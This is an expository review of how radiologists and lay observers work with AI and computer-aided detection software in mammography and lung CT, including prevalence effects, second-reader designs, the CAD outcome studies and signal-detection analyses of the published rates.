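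By the same formulas, the radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues had a d' of about 1.8 in the session and 1.4 in the clinic. If their criterion alone had changed, they would have missed about 17% of cancers at a false-alarm rate of 20%, but they missed 30%. Shorter searches, distractions in the clinic or chance could explain the rest. Pooling the answers of 14 radiologists with different criteria also lowers the calculated d'. Evans and colleagues describe controlled experiments by Gur's group that favour a criterion shift, because prevalence changed radiologists' confidence but not the area under their ROC curves.

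A second reader should be better at correcting misses caused by a short search than misses caused by a strict criterion. A flag can direct a radiologist to a part of the scan they never examined, but if they have already looked at a spot and rejected it, the flag has to change their mind. The Vision & Image Understanding Lab's *New paper by Devi Klein* describes an experiment consistent with this reasoning. Sixteen trained observers looked for small specks and larger masses in simulated breast images, with and without boxes drawn by an AI. The boxes helped most with small signals in three-dimensional images, where a speck may appear in only a few of several hundred slices.

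Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* that the people who label training data also overlook rare positives, and that those errors can carry over into the AI. A system trained on such labels would tend to miss the same findings as its users.

### A simulated second reader

Wolfe's laboratory built the Human-AI Collaboration Tester to study how people work with an AI at different prevalences. Mass General Brigham's *Project 3 Example*, the registration for the seventh experiment in the series (NCT05272189), describes the method. Observers see arrays of coloured shapes, called cases, and judge from the predominant colour whether each array is "bad" or "not bad". The number of shapes of each colour comes from one of two overlapping normal distributions, one for bad cases and one for the rest, as in signal detection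 theory.

The AI is simulated, so the experimenters can set its accuracy exactly. It has a d' of 2.2 and a criterion of 0.5, so it classes 73% of bad cases and 5.5% of the others as bad. In the second-reader condition, the observer decides first. If the AI agrees, nothing happens. If it disagrees, the observer is notified and can change the answer or keep it. In the baseline condition, the observer works alone.

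In the third and fourth experiments, observers with the second reader did better than at baseline when half the cases were bad, but significantly worse than at baseline when only 10% were bad. The registration does not give the size of either difference.

A worked example helps to explain the reversal. Suppose the observer alone recognizes 70% of bad cases and wrongly calls 5% of the others bad, and that the observer's errors are independent of the AI's. In a block of 200 cases, the AI would make these comments:

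| Comment from the AI | Number at 50% prevalence | Number at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly suggests that the observer missed a bad case | 22 | 4 |
| Wrongly suggests that the observer missed a bad case | 5 | 9 |
| Correctly questions an answer of "bad" | 5 | 9 |
| Wrongly questions an answer of "bad" | 19 | 4 |

An observer who accepted every suggestion of a missed case would gain about 17 correct answers at 50% prevalence but lose about five at 10%. An observer who accepted every comment questioning an answer of "bad" would instead lose about 14 correct answers at 50% prevalence and gain about five at 10%.

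A low PPV alone cannot make observers perform worse than they would without the AI, because they could match that performance by ignoring it. At 10% prevalence, the observers must have either changed too many correct answers or made their first decisions less carefully because a check would follow. The first possibility resembles Meyer's experiment with uninformative warnings and is the opposite of alert fatigue.

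Experiment 7 extends the comparison to four prevalences: 10%, 33%, 67% and 90%. Twelve observers each complete eight blocks in random order, one with and one without the second reader at each prevalence. Each block has 20 practice cases and 200 test cases, with feedback on both. After each block with the AI, observers answer three questions about how useful the AI was, so the researchers can compare observers' opinions with their performance.

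The researchers predicted that observers would become stricter as bad cases became rarer, that the second reader would become less effective because fewer of its comments would be correct, and that the two bell curves would have the same width. The range of prevalences makes it possible to test the last prediction. Trueblood (2022) notes that when people identify leukaemia cells, low prevalence produces more misses and high prevalence produces more false alarms. Changing the prevalence should therefore move each observer along an ROC curve. If hit and false-alarm rates are converted to z-values and plotted against each other, bell curves of equal width give a straight line with a slope of 1.

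Earlier search experiments typically found a slope of about 0.6, meaning that evidence from targets varied more than evidence from distractors. With that slope, the standard formula for d' can show a change in sensitivity when only the criterion has moved. For example, an observer who began with 84% hits and 16% false alarms and then became stricter might have 66% hits and 2.3% false alarms, and the formula would show d' rising from 2.0 to 2.4.

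At 10% prevalence, each observer sees only 20 bad cases per block, so one extra miss lowers the hit rate by five percentage points. The laboratory had collected some data before it wrote the registration, so the registration is a weaker safeguard against choosing an analysis to suit the results. Syfrah (2022), a trial-tracking site that updates its entries, lists results for Experiment 7 as posted on 20 January 2026 but gives no figures.

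The simulated AI also differs from most clinical second readers in that it flags doubtful positive answers as well as possible misses. The researchers gave it a strict criterion partly for this purpose. Software that flags only possible misses would produce only the comments in the first two rows of the table, and those comments become less useful when disease is rare.

### Marks on mammograms

Experiments at the University of Warwick come closer to a radiologist's work, because volunteers search an image for a mass. In a study by Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), correct software marks improved detection compared with no software, but volunteers missed many more masses when the software marked the wrong area or marked nothing. Kunar calls this over-reliance. The same study found no low-prevalence effect when volunteers with marks searched for a range of targets, which is closer to what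 radiologists do than searching for a single kind.

Kunar (2022) tested whether the timing of the marks could reduce over-reliance. She took normal mammograms from a public database and inserted a mass into one in ten, using masses from four real cancers. Volunteers with no medical training judged 1,000 images in each condition. Of the 100 images with a mass, 60 had a mark in the right place, 20 had one in the wrong place and 20 had none. A quarter of the 900 normal images also had a mark, so only about 20% of all marks were correct. At a prevalence of 1%, about 2% of the same software's marks would be correct.

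In the first experiment, the marks either appeared with the image or were available on request after a first answer. Volunteers missed 26% of the masses when the marks were automatic and 32% when they were optional, but the false-alarm rate was higher with automatic marks, at 30% versus 17%. When the marks were optional, volunteers looked at them on only 34% of images, and were not significantly more likely to do so when a mass was present. Letting readers decide may prevent many false alarms, but these volunteers were poor at judging when they needed help.

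In the second experiment, another 20 volunteers always saw the marks, either from the start or after giving a first answer. Searching first reduced misses from 29% to 21%, with no significant change in false alarms. This supports using the software as a second reader, which Kunar recommends as the default in clinics. The result also partly addresses a concern from eye-tracking research, in which people covered less of an image on the first look when they knew that marks would follow. Even if Kunar's volunteers were also less thorough at first, searching first still led to fewer missed masses.

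The benefit of searching first came from images with a mark in the wrong place. When the mark was correct, volunteers who searched first missed more masses than those who saw the marks from the start (11% compared with 6%), perhaps because they were reluctant to change an answer they had already given. The benefit therefore depends on the software being wrong fairly often. If the AI marked nearly every mass correctly, volunteers might do better seeing the marks from the start.

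The way the experiment counted hits is also a problem, because volunteers said only whether a mass was present, not where it was. A volunteer could overlook a mass in the upper part of the breast, then see a false mark in the lower part and change the answer to "present". The study would record a hit even though the volunteer had not found the mass. Kunar acknowledges that some responses may have been of this kind. The possibility is hard to dismiss because volunteers took only about half a second over their second answer, compared with 1.3 seconds over the first. In a clinic, a radiologist who recalled a woman for the wrong spot might still find the cancer during further tests, or might clear the spot and send her home.

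Kunar's calculations of discriminability (d') and response criterion (c) add to the doubt. Searching first did not improve discriminability overall, but it made the volunteers more willing to report a mass. That should have produced more false alarms, and Kunar describes the combination of results as puzzling.

### The wording of an alert

A bright box on a mammogram attracts the eye whether or not it is correct, and may cover tissue that the reader needs to see. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, therefore replaced the box with a line of text beside the image. Across four experiments, 152 volunteers each judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a mass. The software gave a positive message on 20 of those 30 and on 90 of the 270 normal images. The experiments varied whether this message was firm ("Cancer Present") or tentative ("Cancer Likely"), and whether the software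 showed no message on the remaining images or a message that cancer was absent or not likely.

Volunteers still over-relied on the software when it gave its results as text. Across the four experiments, they missed more masses when the software had not warned them and raised more false alarms when it had. The gap in misses was larger when the software commented on every image, presumably because volunteers search less after reading "Cancer Absent" than after seeing no message. Showing the firm message only on suspicious images worked best, because it led to the fewest misses and false alarms did not differ significantly between the four experiments.

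When the software showed a message only on images it flagged, volunteers who saw the tentative wording missed more of the flagged masses than of the unflagged ones. Patterson and Kunar could not explain this, and the same wording did not have that effect when every image came with a message. Different groups of volunteers saw the different messages, so some of the apparent effect of wording may reflect differences between the groups. The experiments also had no condition without software, so they cannot show whether any of the messages was better than none.

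Volunteers differed widely, which the averages don't show. With the firm message on suspicious images only, they reported cancer on an average of 16.7% of images (50 of 300), and their average PPV was 67.6%. A volunteer with exactly those averages would have correctly reported 34 cancers, but the set contained only 30. Some volunteers must therefore have reported few images and been right about most of them, while others reported many and were usually wrong. The effect of the same software could vary by reader, from preventing misses to causing false alarms.

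Telling people about the software's weaknesses has had mixed effects. Patterson and Kunar cite an earlier experiment in which describing the software as more fallible reduced over-reliance. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* reports that in a later experiment, greater transparency had no effect on misses and increased false alarms when the software was accurate 33% or 66% of the time. More accurate software reduced misses.

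### From volunteers to radiologists

Patterson and Kunar defend using untrained volunteers by arguing that everyone searches in broadly the same way. They also note that the proportion of cancers that radiologists missed in the clinic in the 2013 study was similar to the proportion missed in the laboratory. This similarity is weak support because miss rates depend on how hard the chosen targets are to see. Better support comes from the 2013 study's finding that radiologists missed more of the same cancers when these appeared among ordinary screening cases.

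The two sets of stimuli test different parts of a radiologist's task. Kunar chose masses that volunteers could clearly distinguish once they looked at them, so most misses probably came from incomplete searches. Wolfe's coloured arrays require almost no search but are hard to judge because the evidence is ambiguous. A 5 mm spot in the lung is hard both to find and to judge. Radiologists can also compare earlier scans and consult the patient's history, but the volunteers could not. Agarwal and colleagues found that such contextual information improved radiologists' assessments.

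Laboratory tests also differ from clinical practice in the feedback they give. Wolfe's laboratory told observers after each case whether they were right, because feedback is known to strengthen the low-prevalence effect. Radiologists may wait months to learn that they missed a cancer, if they ever do. Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Project 2 example feedback x prevalence using dermatology stimuli* describes a 2018 experiment by Levari and colleagues in which people judged whether dots between blue and purple were blue. As blue dots became rarer, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) examines whether feedback explains why the two lines of research disagree.

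The experiments with feedback may therefore exaggerate how strict radiologists become. Kunar's volunteers received no feedback during the main trials, but she tested them only at 10% prevalence, so her data cannot show whether rarity made them stricter or more lenient. The radiologists in the 2013 study had no case-by-case feedback either, and their misses still rose, so the low-prevalence effect does not seem to depend on feedback.

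Tests with clinicians give a mixed picture of how much they rely on AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which researchers secretly altered some of the AI's assessments. Radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of 180 cases when they saw it before deciding. When they saw it after an initial reading, they changed a correct answer to match it in 33.9% of another 180. The difference is well within chance, so reading first gave no clear protection from bad advice, although Kunar's results might suggest that it would. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which mammogram readers using real AI made fewer fixations per second on cancers that the software had missed, which also points to over-reliance.

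Endoscopists did better in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, in which 21 of them diagnosed lesions in 504 colonoscopy videos with and without an AI's opinion. They were more inclined to follow the AI when it was right (odds ratio 3.48) than when it was wrong (odds ratio 1.85), and the endoscopists and AI together outperformed either alone. But every video showed a lesion, so the endoscopists did not have to search for rare findings or deal with flags on normal tissue.

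Tests on clinicians also tend to use enriched sets, so their results may not hold at ordinary prevalence. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists acted as second readers after either an AI or another radiologist. The final decisions caught 85.2% of cancers when the AI read first and 90.7% when a radiologist did. The researchers estimated that at a prevalence of 0.6%, 20.8% of women would be recalled with the AI as first reader and 16.8% with a radiologist. These estimates assume the same sensitivity and specificity as in the enriched set. If radiologists apply a stricter threshold for recall in ordinary screening, as they appear to have done in the 2013 study, they would recall fewer women and miss more cancers than estimated.

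Prevalence in the AI experiments was also much higher than in screening. The lowest rate in both the Boston and the Warwick studies was 10%, about 30 times the rate in the clinic that Evans and colleagues studied. At that clinic's rate, a 200-case block would usually contain one cancer or none, too few to measure a hit rate. The sessions were also short, lasting about two hours in Kunar's study and half an hour in Patterson and Kunar's. Volunteers could learn that many marks were wrong, but they did not work through months of false alarms.

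## Computer-aided mammography in the United States, 1998 to 2015

On 26 June 1998 the FDA approved the ImageChecker M1000, according to Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*. The system, from R2 Technology in California, was the first computer-aided detection (CAD) software for mammography, and its maker intended it as a second reader.

Radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) for less than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

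### Marks on film

The system converted each film to a digital image and searched it for masses and clusters of calcifications, which are tiny deposits of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer. It displayed the image with a small mark on each suspicious place. It was better at finding calcifications than masses. CancerNetwork's *CAD Accurate in Digital Images* describes a test in which a CAD system marked 98% of the calcifications and 86% of the masses on film, with an average of 0.5 false marks on each normal image.

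A standard examination has four images, so that rate means about two false marks per healthy woman. Timothy Freer, who directed a breast centre in Plano, Texas, gave an overall figure of 0.7 marks per film, or 2.8 per examination, in a talk covered by AuntMinnie's *Microcalcifications can’t escape CAD-enhanced mammography*. If false marks follow a Poisson distribution with an average of two, about 86% of healthy women have at least one, so the presence of a mark gave the radiologist almost no information about whether a woman had cancer.

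### The Plano study

Freer and Ulissey published the best-known early study of the system in 2001. It covered 12,860 women who came for routine screening at the Plano centre. One of two experienced radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's marks, then immediately looked again at the marked places. Oncology NEWS International's *Use of CAD Increases the Early Detection of Breast Cancer by 20%* reports that the radiologists found 41 cancers unaided, 32 of which the software had also marked. They found another eight, all at an early stage, after checking the marks.

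The rate of recall for further tests rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, so about 150 more women were recalled, or roughly 19 for each extra cancer found. This was close to the 20 recalls per cancer in the unaided reading. The share of biopsies that found cancer stayed at 38%.

At 2.8 marks per examination, the radiologists must have seen about 36,000 marks, or about 4,500 for each additional cancer found. They recalled only about 150 more women, so they dismissed more than 99% of the marks while finding eight more cancers.

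The gain of a fifth is based on those eight women. Allowing for chance, the true gain could be between about 8% and 38%. In *Screening mammograms*, Morton, Whaley and colleagues used the same method on 21,349 mammograms and also found eight extra cancers, but these added to 105 others, a gain of less than 8%.

### Results from ordinary practice

In April 2007 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a much less favourable study by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues. *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* (Ridley, 2007) describes the findings and the reaction to them. Fenton's team used records of 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities adopted the ImageChecker during that time. The team compared results at these seven before and after adoption, and also with results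 at the 36 facilities that never used CAD.

At the seven facilities, sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, the recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, and radiologists ordered about 20% more biopsies. The number of cancers found hardly changed, from 4.15 per 1,000 mammograms before CAD to 4.20 after. The team estimated that CAD led to 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer found, about eight times as many recalls as in Plano.

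Only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, so the study was too small to show whether CAD found more cancers. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate after adoption was 3.51 to 4.98 per 1,000, which just includes a gain as large as Freer's. The team calculated that good statistical power would require about 750,000 mammograms.

Lehman and colleagues analysed 625,625 digital mammograms from 323,973 women, read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) for about four-fifths of the mammograms. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. Radiologists recalled 8.7% of women when they used CAD and 9.1% when they did not. They found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way, and after adjustment for differences between the women, the confidence interval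 excluded a 20% increase in the detection rate with CAD.

The study also included 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without CAD. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup result, which is consistent with anything from a large loss of sensitivity to almost none.

### Where the results fall on the ROC plane

The table applies the formulas for d' and c to the published rates.

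| Readings | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton's seven facilities, before CAD | 80.4% | 9.8% | 2.15 | 0.22 |
| The same facilities, after CAD | 84.0% | 12.8% | 2.13 | 0.07 |
| Lehman and colleagues, all readings without CAD | 87.3% | 8.6% | 2.51 | 0.11 |
| Lehman and colleagues, all readings with CAD | 85.3% | 8.4% | 2.43 | 0.16 |
| The 107 radiologists, without CAD | 89.6% | 10.4% | 2.52 | 0.00 |
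| The 107 radiologists, with CAD | 83.3% | 9.3% | 2.29 | 0.18 |

The seven facilities moved almost exactly along their old ROC curve. Their radiologists became more willing to recall women, and a more lenient criterion alone would produce the same small rise in sensitivity. Readers in an enriched test did the same. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms, 31 of them from women whose cancer was detected only after that screening. With CAD, the hit rate rose from 32% to 42% and the false-alarm rate from 17% to 24%, so d' stayed at about 0.5.

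Fenton's team nevertheless reported a lower ROC curve with CAD, with an area under the curve of 0.871 compared with 0.919 without it. The team used data from all 43 facilities, adjusted for differences between them, and included the radiologists' graded assessments as well as their recall decisions. The simpler before-and-after figures are too imprecise to contradict this result, because with 156 cancers, d' after adoption could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 2.4.

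In the larger study, the point for CAD lies slightly below the curve for unaided reading, and the drop is clearer among the 107 radiologists. They also became somewhat stricter about calling a mammogram positive with CAD, but that explains little of their loss of sensitivity, because the unaided curve would still have given about 88% at their lower false-alarm rate. In Lehman and colleagues' own ROC analysis, accuracy was also significantly lower with CAD.

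Only the Plano radiologists found more cancers with computer aid than their higher recall rate alone would explain. Their sensitivity is unknown because nobody knows how many cancers they missed, but this conclusion barely depends on it. If 60 of the women had cancer, using a more lenient criterion to recall the same number of extra women would have raised the number of cancers found from 41 to about 43, whereas the radiologists found 49.

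### What each design could measure

In Plano, the same radiologist read the same films twice within minutes, so differences between patients, readers or equipment cannot explain the eight extra cancers. But the unaided reading was not quite the same as reading without CAD, because the radiologists knew that the marks would follow. Robert Nishikawa of the University of Chicago raised this objection at Freer's talk, suggesting that the radiologists might have overlooked calcifications because they knew the software was good at finding them.

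Suppose a radiologist normally finds 85 of every 100 cancers, but reads less carefully when expecting the software's marks and finds only 72. If the marks then lead to 14 more, a study like Freer's would report a gain of 19%, from 72 to 86, although only one more cancer per 100 would be found than without the software. The eye-tracking research that Kunar cites makes such an effect plausible, but nobody measured its size in Plano. The method also attributes every cancer found on the second look to the software, including any the radiologist would have caught by looking again without marks.

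Comparing facilities or periods avoids this problem, since the unaided radiologists expect no help. It also captures the whole effect of CAD on a clinic, including any carelessness CAD causes. But facilities that buy CAD may differ from the rest in ways the records do not show, and a facility's patients can change over time. Comparing each radiologist with themselves removes differences in skill, but the 107 radiologists may have seen different patients at the sites with CAD. Neither large study established whether radiologists completed an unaided reading before they displayed the marks, as the system's instructions required. The studies therefore measured CAD as clinics used it, and it might perform better under other conditions.

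A randomized trial could have separated these explanations. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) reports a large randomized British trial that compared one reader using CAD with two human readers, and concludes that CAD could be an alternative to the second reader. The trial had no group with a single unaided reader, so it could not measure what CAD added to American practice.

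### The defenders' replies

Several radiologists and R2's new owner, Hologic, disputed Fenton's study as soon as it appeared. Stamatia Destounis, a breast radiologist in Rochester, New York, told Ridley that the radiologists with CAD were less experienced and still learning to respond to the marks. Fenton answered that the seven facilities had used CAD for an average of 18 months. The results changed little when his team excluded the first three months of use, and the team found no sign that the effects faded. Lehman and colleagues later excluded each radiologist's first year with CAD and again saw no difference. Inexperience with the software is therefore unlikely to explain Fenton's results.

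Selection bias is harder to rule out. Destounis and Andy Smith of Hologic pointed out that women at the facilities without CAD were at higher risk of cancer. This difference matters for the comparison between facilities, but much less for the change within the seven that adopted CAD, because their patients and radiologists stayed similar. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for age, race and time since the last mammogram, but acknowledged that radiologists may have used CAD more for difficult cases.

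The software had also improved. In January 1999 the FDA approved a version that made fewer unnecessary marks (beudamed, *P970058 S002*), and in April 2000 it approved another (beudamed, *P970058 S006*). Both approvals fell within the period that Fenton's team studied. Lehman and colleagues tested later systems on digital images and still found no benefit, which greatly weakens the improved software as a defence of that era's CAD.

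Other findings still supported CAD. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a 2008 study by Gromet in which single readers had higher sensitivity with CAD and only slightly more recalls. Critics also objected that Fenton's team had not measured the cancers' size. CAD might help mainly by finding cancers while they are small, which total counts would not show.

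The largest disagreement was over ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. DCIS often appears as calcifications, which the software detected well. At the seven facilities in Fenton's study, detection of DCIS rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 and detection of invasive cancer fell from 2.98 to 2.63, though both changes could be due to chance. Lehman and colleagues found significantly more DCIS with CAD (1.2 cases per 1,000) than without it (0.9), but almost no difference in invasive cancer.

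Stephen Feig, a radiologist at the University of California, Irvine, argued that finding more DCIS was a benefit because most of it would become invasive. Fenton replied that many such lesions may grow too slowly ever to cause trouble, or would be found on a later mammogram while still treatable. Neither study followed women long enough to show who was right. Measuring sensitivity doesn't resolve the disagreement either, because undetected DCIS seldom causes symptoms within a year and so is seldom counted as a miss.

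### Why sensitivity might fall

Missing marks may help explain why the 107 radiologists found fewer cancers with CAD. Lehman and colleagues cite a reader study by Taplin's group in which radiologists were less likely to report a visible mass if the software had not marked it.

AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* describes a similar result in 30 students who searched for a letter T among similar shapes. They missed more targets when the software missed them too, especially when only 10% of images contained a target. In a second experiment, the software showed its assessment of a spot only after the student had selected it. Its misses then did not affect performance, and when targets were rare, the students did slightly better with the software than without it. This arrangement cannot point out spots the reader has not noticed, so it lacks one of the main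 benefits of a second reader.

False marks may have become less harmful over time. Recall rates rose at the facilities that adopted CAD before 2003, but in the later study they were no higher with CAD than without it. Radiologists may have learned to dismiss the marks, whether through fatigue or good judgment, although the later study also covered different facilities and newer equipment. If they did learn to dismiss them, they avoided extra recalls but also lost most of the potential benefit of correct marks.

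By 2012, radiologists used CAD for 83% of the screening mammograms in the registries that Lehman and colleagues studied. The researchers put its cost at more than $400 million a year. The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* (2015) summarizes the commentary that Fenton wrote to accompany their paper.

### Judging the probability behind a mark

Jay Hegdé's laboratory at Augusta University later tested whether radiologists could interpret CAD results. For *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (2022), Branch, Williams and colleagues recruited 28 radiologists, including three mammography specialists, at two annual meetings of the Radiological Society of North America. On each of 20 trials, a radiologist received the prevalence of cancer, the software's hit rate and false-alarm rate, and its result for a mammogram that the radiologist never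 saw. The radiologist then used a slider to estimate the probability of cancer.

Radiologists estimated the probability of cancer from the software's verdict in scenarios where prevalence was 0.5% or 5%, the hit rate was 95% or 100%, and the false-alarm rate ranged from 5% to 95%. With a prevalence of 0.5%, a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the probability of cancer after a positive verdict is about 9%. The radiologists' estimates were on average 30 percentage points too high. Prevalence had no significant effect on their estimates, and the false-alarm rate influenced them only after a positive verdict. Some radiologists gave a substantial probability of cancer after a negative verdict from software with a 100% hit rate, although cancer is impossible in that case.

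Part of the average error comes from the study's design, because the correct answer never exceeded about 51% after a positive verdict or 5% after a negative one. Even random guesses from 0 to 100 would have been too high on average. The failure to use prevalence is more informative, because raising prevalence from 0.5% to 5% should have made many of the answers several times higher.

In a second experiment, 25 people without medical training decided whether to recall the patient. They recalled 83% of patients with a positive verdict and 38% of those with a negative one, and recalled more often when they had estimated a higher probability of cancer. Branch and colleagues suspect that radiologists would do the same, but they did not test this. However, the Plano radiologists, who had the films in front of them, dismissed nearly every mark. Radiologists may be poor at calculating how likely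 a mark is to indicate cancer, but still learn from experience that most marks are wrong. Branch and colleagues suggest that software should display the probability of cancer itself.

### Scores on the marks

According to Innolitics, MammoScreen, a later deep-learning system that radiologists use as a concurrent reader, gives each mark a level of suspicion and also scores each breast and the whole examination. The number of marks per examination depends on the lowest score that the software displays, so a false-mark count is hard to interpret without that cut-off and the sensitivity at that cut-off.

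If the software in Plano had made a tenth as many marks, or about one for every four examinations, it would still have made 450 for each extra cancer found. For one mark in 20 to lead to an extra cancer, it could have marked only about one examination in 80, making more than 200 times fewer marks than it did, and it would still have had to mark all eight of the cancers that the radiologists had missed.

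## Small lung nodules on CT and chest X-rays

Most small nodules on chest CT are harmless, so software can mark a real nodule and still waste the radiologist's time. Gounder (2026), in the newsletter *Underlying Conditions*, reports that doctors find a nodule in about 1.6 million Americans a year and that more than 95% of these nodules are not cancer. Studies of nodule detection usually count a flag on a harmless nodule as a success, although the flag can lead to the same checks and repeat scans as a false alarm.

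### Why a nodule can look like a vessel

A CT scan shows the chest as a stack of cross-sections, or slices. A blood vessel that crosses a slice at a right angle appears as a round dot, and so does a nodule of the same width. Radiologists tell the two apart by scrolling through the neighbouring slices. A vessel continues from one slice to the next and may branch, while a nodule's dot shrinks and disappears.

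A 5 mm nodule appears on about five consecutive images when slices are 1 mm thick, but on only one or two when they are 5 mm thick, so a radiologist has little chance to follow it from one image to the next. Thick slices also make the nodule fainter, because each point in the image averages the tissue through the depth of the slice. Radiologists call this the partial volume effect. A 4 mm nodule wholly inside a 5 mm slice fills at most 80% of its depth, so it keeps at most 80% of its contrast with the surrounding lung. If half the nodule lies in the next slice, it has at most 40% of that contrast in each image. A vessel running straight through the slice keeps all its contrast, so it can stand out more than a nodule of the same width. Ground-glass nodules, which are hazy patches rather than solid lumps, have little contrast even on thin slices.

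Software also loses this information on thicker slices, and its training may make the loss worse. Companies typically train their systems on slices of 1 to 1.25 mm, while many hospitals still read thicker ones (Watanabe, Morisaka and colleagues, 2026, *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists for pulmonary nodule detection*).

### What the pooled reader studies found

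*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance in CT-Based Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven studies in which radiologists read the same scans with and without software. Pooled sensitivity was 1.39 times as high with the software (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.79). Of the five studies that counted false alarms, four found between 0.05 and 1.86 more per scan with the software, and one found slightly fewer. At the top of that range, a radiologist who reads 50 scans in a day would raise 93 extra false alarms.

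The ratio of 1.39 comes from only three of the seven studies, and it depends heavily on how well the radiologists did alone. A gain of 14 percentage points gives a ratio of 1.47 for a reader whose unaided sensitivity is 30%, but 1.2 for one at 70%. In the second-reader studies, unaided sensitivity ranged from 21% to more than 73%. The absolute gain of 14 points (11 to 18) varied much less between studies and is the better summary. The studies appeared between 2010 and 2022, so some of the software is older than current deep-learning systems.

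Sensitivity rose by 16.3 percentage points for nodules up to 5 mm (7.4 to 25.3) and by 13.5 points for those of 6 to 10 mm (7.3 to 19.7). These size groups are approximate. One study's figure for the smaller sizes covered every nodule of 3 mm or more, and its figure for the larger sizes every nodule of 5 mm or more, so many nodules counted in both. Given this overlap and the wide intervals, the data do not show that software helps more with the smallest nodules.

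Singh and colleagues also warn that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow. The main analysis compared 2,672 readings with software and the same number without it. It treated every reading as independent, but several radiologists read each scan, each with and without the software. When ten radiologists all miss the same faint nodule, their readings provide less information than if each had missed a different one. A proper analysis would need the paired results for each reader and scan, which none of the studies published.

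The scans were also far from typical of screening. In most of the studies that reported nodule counts, the scans averaged two to four nodules each, and in one study they averaged 9.5. Radiologists in those studies rarely saw a series of flags on scans without nodules.

### Radiologists and commercial software in Yamanashi

Watanabe's team tested two commercial systems on routine hospital scans with 5 mm slices at the University of Yamanashi in Japan. The 102 patients had 353 nodules or larger masses, 96 of them smaller than 6 mm. Two radiologists and the two systems each read the scans alone.

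| Reader or system | Sensitivity | False alarms per scan | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A, 19 years' experience | 90.4% | 1.61 | 66.0% |
| Reader B, 5 years' experience | 94.3% | 3.56 | 47.8% |
| Fujifilm system | 89.2% | 5.28 | 36.9% |
| Plusman system | 80.2% | 7.97 | 25.8% |

Both radiologists found more nodules than either system and raised fewer false alarms. Reader B had no significant trouble with any type of nodule, which Watanabe and colleagues attribute to expertise. But reader B had much less experience than reader A and raised more than twice as many false alarms, so a more lenient criterion for marking nodules is at least as likely an explanation.

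The software falsely marked places where a vessel forks, joints between the ribs and breastbone, and fluid between the lobes of the lung. Some of the Plusman system's false alarms may have been real nodules. It marks nodules 2 mm or larger, but the reference standard included only solid nodules of at least 3 mm and ground-glass nodules of at least 5 mm, so a correct mark on a 2.5 mm nodule counted as a false alarm.

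All the patients had known or suspected cancer. The scans averaged 3.5 nodules each, and six patients with at least ten nodules each accounted for 39% of all nodules. If scans contained a tenth as many nodules, and the Fujifilm system kept the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, its PPV would fall from 37% to about 5.5%. The fall might be smaller in practice, because an earlier Japanese study found few false alarms when the same system read thin-slice screening scans. Those scans also showed less of the other lung disease that complicates hospital scans. Nobody read the Yamanashi scans at both thicknesses, so the effect of slice thickness alone is unknown.

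The systems and radiologists had trouble with different nodules, which is promising for the use of AI as a second reader. Reader A was more likely to miss ground-glass nodules and those beside vessels. The Fujifilm system was weaker near the centre of the lungs, and the Plusman system missed some masses of 3 cm or more. Both systems found one ground-glass nodule that both radiologists had missed. However, reader A missed only 34 nodules. Even if the Fujifilm system had marked all 34, its 539 false alarms would have meant about 16 for each extra nodule found.

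### Enriched scans and ordinary patients

A reader study published in January 2026, *Deep Learning Model with Nodule Indexing Tailored to Early-Stage Lung Cancer Detection*, had better results. Schroeder, Cormier and colleagues asked 16 American radiologists to read 340 scans with and without an AI, a month apart. Cancer was present on 133 of the scans, and the researchers deliberately included many subtle cases from the early rounds of the National Lung Screening Trial, a large American trial of CT screening.

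With AI assistance, the radiologists' mean sensitivity rose from 58.5% to 72.7%, while specificity stayed at about 92%. By the standard formulas, d' rose from about 1.6 to 2.0, so the radiologists had moved to a higher ROC curve rather than just becoming more willing to flag findings. They also read 13% faster. Yee's *AI improves radiologists' performance for identifying lung cancer on CT* reports that the improvement was greatest for small nodules and cancers under 10 mm. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 80.4%, with 1.37 false alarms per scan, so the radiologists must have overlooked or rejected some of its correct marks.

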